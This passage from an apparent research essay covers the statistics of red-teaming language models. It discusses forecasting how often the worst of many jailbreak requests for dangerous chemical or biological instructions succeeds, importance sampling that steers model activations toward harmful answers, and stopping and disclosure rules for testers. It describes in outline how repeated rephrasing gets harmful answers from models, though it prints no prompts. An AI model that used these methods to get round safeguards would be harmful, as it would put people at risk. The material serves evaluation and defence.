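None of the 1,000 tested requests works reliably, but the forecast is that someone who tries 100,000 will find one that works more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. To save computing power, in most of the tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller trial that counted any answer with a telling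 keyword, 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

They also used the forecasts to allocate computing power. An automated red team could write its prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed to use 10 to 100 times as much computing power per prompt. After a small trial of each model, they forecast which would produce the most effective prompt within a fixed compute budget. The forecasts were right in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always picking the model that was more often better. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. The average gain is modest, but most of the mistakes came when the choice made little difference.

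Estimating a tiny probability for every request requires sampling many answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 5 in the altered copy. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a harmful answer, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the team would see no harmful answers 95 percent of the time.

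The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning. Angell and colleagues also showed that asking once can miss most of the requests a model will eventually answer harmfully. When given 313 harmful requests once each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64 percent. Rephrasing one request to Llama raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent.

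Altering the model requires access to its weights, which outside evaluators rarely have. The experiments also used small models answering single questions without extended reasoning. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that works without the weights and applies it to ten open-weight models and two frontier ones. On the frontier models, it measured only their tendency to produce excessively long output.

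### How targeted testing distorts the estimates

The simplest forms of these estimates treat tests as independent random draws from one unchanging source. Red-teamers use each answer to choose the next prompt, return to weaknesses they have found and share tricks with colleagues, so their tests fit this assumption poorly.

Suppose the team in the first example retries each of its 25 once-seen problems and reproduces 20 of them. Only five problems have now been seen exactly once in 525 sessions, so the Good-Turing estimate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. The retries confirmed that 20 problems are real, but they gave the team no information about how many are still hidden. If the team instead avoids problems it has already seen, nearly every problem it finds will be new, and the estimate will be too high.

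Fuzzing tools that learn from earlier inputs have the same difficulty, because their chance of finding a particular error rises as they learn. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and develop new estimators to allow for it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach have tended to be too low. They set out experiments to test a proposed remedy, which is to wait until the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The example team, with 25 seen once and ten seen twice, is far from that point and may never reach it if the model has many very rare problems.

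A simpler solution is to reserve some sessions for random tests and calculate the estimates from those alone. The team could draw 100 replayed conversations at random, or 100 attacks from a list it wrote beforehand, and leave any follow-up work out of the count. Random sessions usually find fewer problems per hour, but they make the estimate usable.

The result then applies only to the source the tests were drawn from. A low failure rate in ordinary conversations gives little information about a determined attacker, who will keep rewording a request until it works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that red-teaming results can estimate a risk only relative to a stated threat model, including how likely each kind of attack is. No formula can account for problems that the tests could never reveal.

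### A stopping rule

According to *Statistical Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (2018), security researchers mostly rely on experience to decide when to stop. Some suggested rules use the rate of discovery. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas would continue until their bound falls below the risk the developer tolerates. A discovery rate shows whether more of the same testing is worthwhile, while a risk limit shows whether the product is acceptable. A red team needs both:

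1. Before testing, set a limit for each area on the rate of serious problems that the team will accept, and fix the dates on which it will check progress.
2. At each check, estimate what the next block of hours would find, and move those hours if they would reduce more risk elsewhere.
3. Declare an area finished only when the upper end of the estimate is below the limit and a different method or team has found no new serious problem.
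4. If time runs out first, report the area as unfinished.

For the second step, suppose the 500 sessions took 250 hours. Another 50 hours would allow 100 more sessions, in which the Good-Toulmin formula predicts about 4.6 new kinds of problem. If one kind in ten is serious, the team can expect to find about 0.5 serious ones. It should keep testing this area unless it expects to prevent more harm in another.

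For the third step, a limit of 1 percent requires 300 random sessions without a serious failure. If one session fails, the team needs about 474 in total to support the same limit. The team has to set the dates beforehand, because a team that can restart the count will eventually succeed by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 sessions in a row, but a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 separate attempts. The team can legitimately restart the count after it has actually fixed the problem, but not after a failure it can't explain.

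Some dangers are too severe for this kind of limit. If one success could kill thousands of people, even a rate of one in a million may be unacceptable, and the team cannot run enough tests to show that the rate is lower. So it must rely on other evidence, such as whether specialists can get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards off. If they can, the developer needs stronger safeguards or tighter access, even if further test sessions find no failures.

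Many teams will reach their deadline before they satisfy the stopping rule. An evaluator with three days of access can still calculate what they would probably have found in three more, which gives the developer a reason to grant or refuse more time.

### What to disclose

A total such as the 5,000 hours that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 does not tell a reader how thoroughly testers examined any one danger. A useful report would give:

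- **Hours per area**, with the computing power, days of access and number of sessions, so that readers can judge what a clean result is worth.
- **Reasons for the split**, including the original risk weights, their ranges and the size of the reserve.
- **Changes made during testing**, with the result that prompted each one and any fixes to the model.
- **Finds by source**, showing which came from ranked areas, random sessions, open-ended searches or outside teams, how many times each kind appeared, and which sources found it independently.
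- **Areas left untested or unfinished**, with the reason, such as missing expertise or lack of time.

With the fourth item, outsiders could calculate the estimates themselves. If most of the serious problems came from a small reserve of hours, they could also see that the ranking was a poor guide for allocating the other hours.

A list of untested areas could help attackers decide where to look, so developers have good reason to share the sensitive details only with government testers or outside reviewers until the gaps are closed, and to publish them afterward. They have less reason to withhold the hours spent testing each area, since no one can learn how to misuse a model from "biological weapons: 400 hours".
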